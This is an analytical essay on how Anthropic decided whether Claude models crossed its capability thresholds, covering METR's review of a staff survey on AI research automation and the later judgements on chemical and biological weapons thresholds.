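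Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) stated that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold requiring ASL-3 safeguards, but could not rule it out. The company did determine that the model had not reached the next threshold, which would have required ASL-4 safeguards. Its policy required this second finding for any model released under ASL-3.

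Most of the evidence came from comparing Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tasks, including those about acquiring a virus, and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, and tests of virology, DNA screening evasion and other skills. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

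These comparisons show that Opus 4 was more capable than its predecessor, but they don't separately establish whether its help was significant or whether people with basic training could use it.

"Some" of Anthropic's outside testing partners reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not say how many partners it had or what the others thought. The others may have disagreed or may not have addressed the point. The partners were describing the model's performance, not judging whether it met the threshold. Anthropic also consulted specialists from Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere, but it described their role as helping it understand how an attack might happen.

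Anthropic had made part of the decision in advance, which made the finding less important. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became compulsory and to start improving them early. It also reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

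No vote is on record. Anthropic reached no verdict on the lower threshold, so its views on the conditions could not contradict one. They could have done so only if Anthropic had later tried to settle the question.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It conceded that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude models, so it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

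METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, the most important question is whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher (an L4) within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

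| | "Unlikely" | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

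The effect of the follow-up depends on the quota, which Anthropic hasn't published. Under a simple-majority or two-thirds rule, the finding would have passed on the first responses alone. Under a three-quarters rule, which requires 12 "unlikely" answers, it would have passed only after the follow-up. Under a rule that required all 16 people to answer "unlikely", it would have failed both times, first because five people gave another answer and then because one never answered directly. Anthropic's original sentence in effect counted that last person as a no.

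Contacting only the people with worrying answers could also bias the result. Suppose two of the five and two of the eleven had misread the question. Correcting all four mistakes would leave the count at 11 to 5, but correcting only the two among the five would change it to 13 to 3. METR received summaries of the conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure, but it pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

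The 50% cut-off is a bigger problem. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely". But a company that considered a missed crossing four times as bad as a false alarm would have a cut-off of 20%, so it should treat 40% as a crossing. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also criticised the framing. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and its opening line said that Anthropic would use the survey to rule that level in or out. The table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could nudge employees towards low answers. Anyone who cared about the outcome would also know which answer to give.

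In the theory's terms, employees answered the main question with a verdict, or more exactly a forecast of one. The table also included a question about which abilities of an L4 the model would still lack, so Anthropic may have learned something about their reasons. The published counts cover only the verdict, so no one outside the company could tell if, for example, eight people thought the model lacked judgment and seven thought it couldn't manage long projects.

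### Agreement on the finding, disagreement on the reasons

METR's review contains the clearest published disagreement between a developer and an outside evaluator over this kind of evidence. Its reasoning is unusually easy to follow because METR assessed several of Anthropic's claims separately.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | significant issues | agrees |
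| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | significant issues | uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from such automation is very low | significant issues | agrees |

METR accepted the condition and the conclusion but doubted the rule that connects them. One reason was that progress could accelerate dramatically if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, yet this would not count as full automation under Anthropic's test. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become dangerous to automate before other fields did.

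METR's answers are consistent because it based its conclusion on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

A vote on the conclusion alone would have recorded that METR and Anthropic agreed, but not that their reasons differed. The difference matters for later models because METR's second reason depends on months of public use, which a developer doesn't have when it decides whether to release a model. METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

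The arrangement wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review during this trial period. METR reported no redactions, however, and said it wants to remove the general veto in future.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again did not rely entirely on the yes-or-no answer. Its policy required a detailed case about misalignment risks once a model crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a sabotage risk report, because it had already committed to writing one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

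By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting on two conditions. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it found that the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff and had not caused the "dramatic" acceleration described in the company's policy. The second condition covers the possibility that METR thought the earlier argument had missed. Because neither condition was met, the verdict is "not crossed" whether the threshold requires both or only one.

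### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial set of notes on the policy, defines CB-1 as significantly helping people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons and better-resourced teams.

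The wording of the CB-1 findings varies. The same notes describe Claude Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections, again "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", according to its Transparency Hub. "Treating" is the weaker wording, as in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, so people who disagree about whether a model has crossed CB-1 could all accept it.

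The notes page *Section 2* describes a shift, since version 3.0 of the policy, from yes-or-no findings towards overall risk assessments. But Anthropic still needs a definite answer on the CB-2 threshold, which has been more difficult. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

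These findings depend heavily on human judgment. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2. It found that the conclusion rested mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to use the model for dangerous work. The model fell short in strategic judgment, expert-level ideas, and giving technical guidance with appropriate confidence. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated CB-2 test in May, with Claude Opus 4.8.

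If a model needs all three abilities to replace a specialist, three testers could split as A, B and C did, with each tester finding a different ability missing. All three would then vote "not crossed", even though two of the three would credit the model with each ability. We can't tell from a summary of the model's failings whether this happened, and there is no record of any vote by the testers.

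The CB-2 findings also depend on a definition that Anthropic had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model crosses CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Someone could therefore conclude that a model gives a capable team significant help but has not crossed CB-2.

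Anthropic calls the change a clarification. It took effect on 26 May, two days before the release of Opus 4.8 and two weeks before that of Mythos 5, so Anthropic had probably already tested at least Opus 4.8. If the change was only a clarification, the verdict on Mythos 5 should be the same under either version. What Anthropic wrote about the model's help for well-resourced attackers makes that uncertain.
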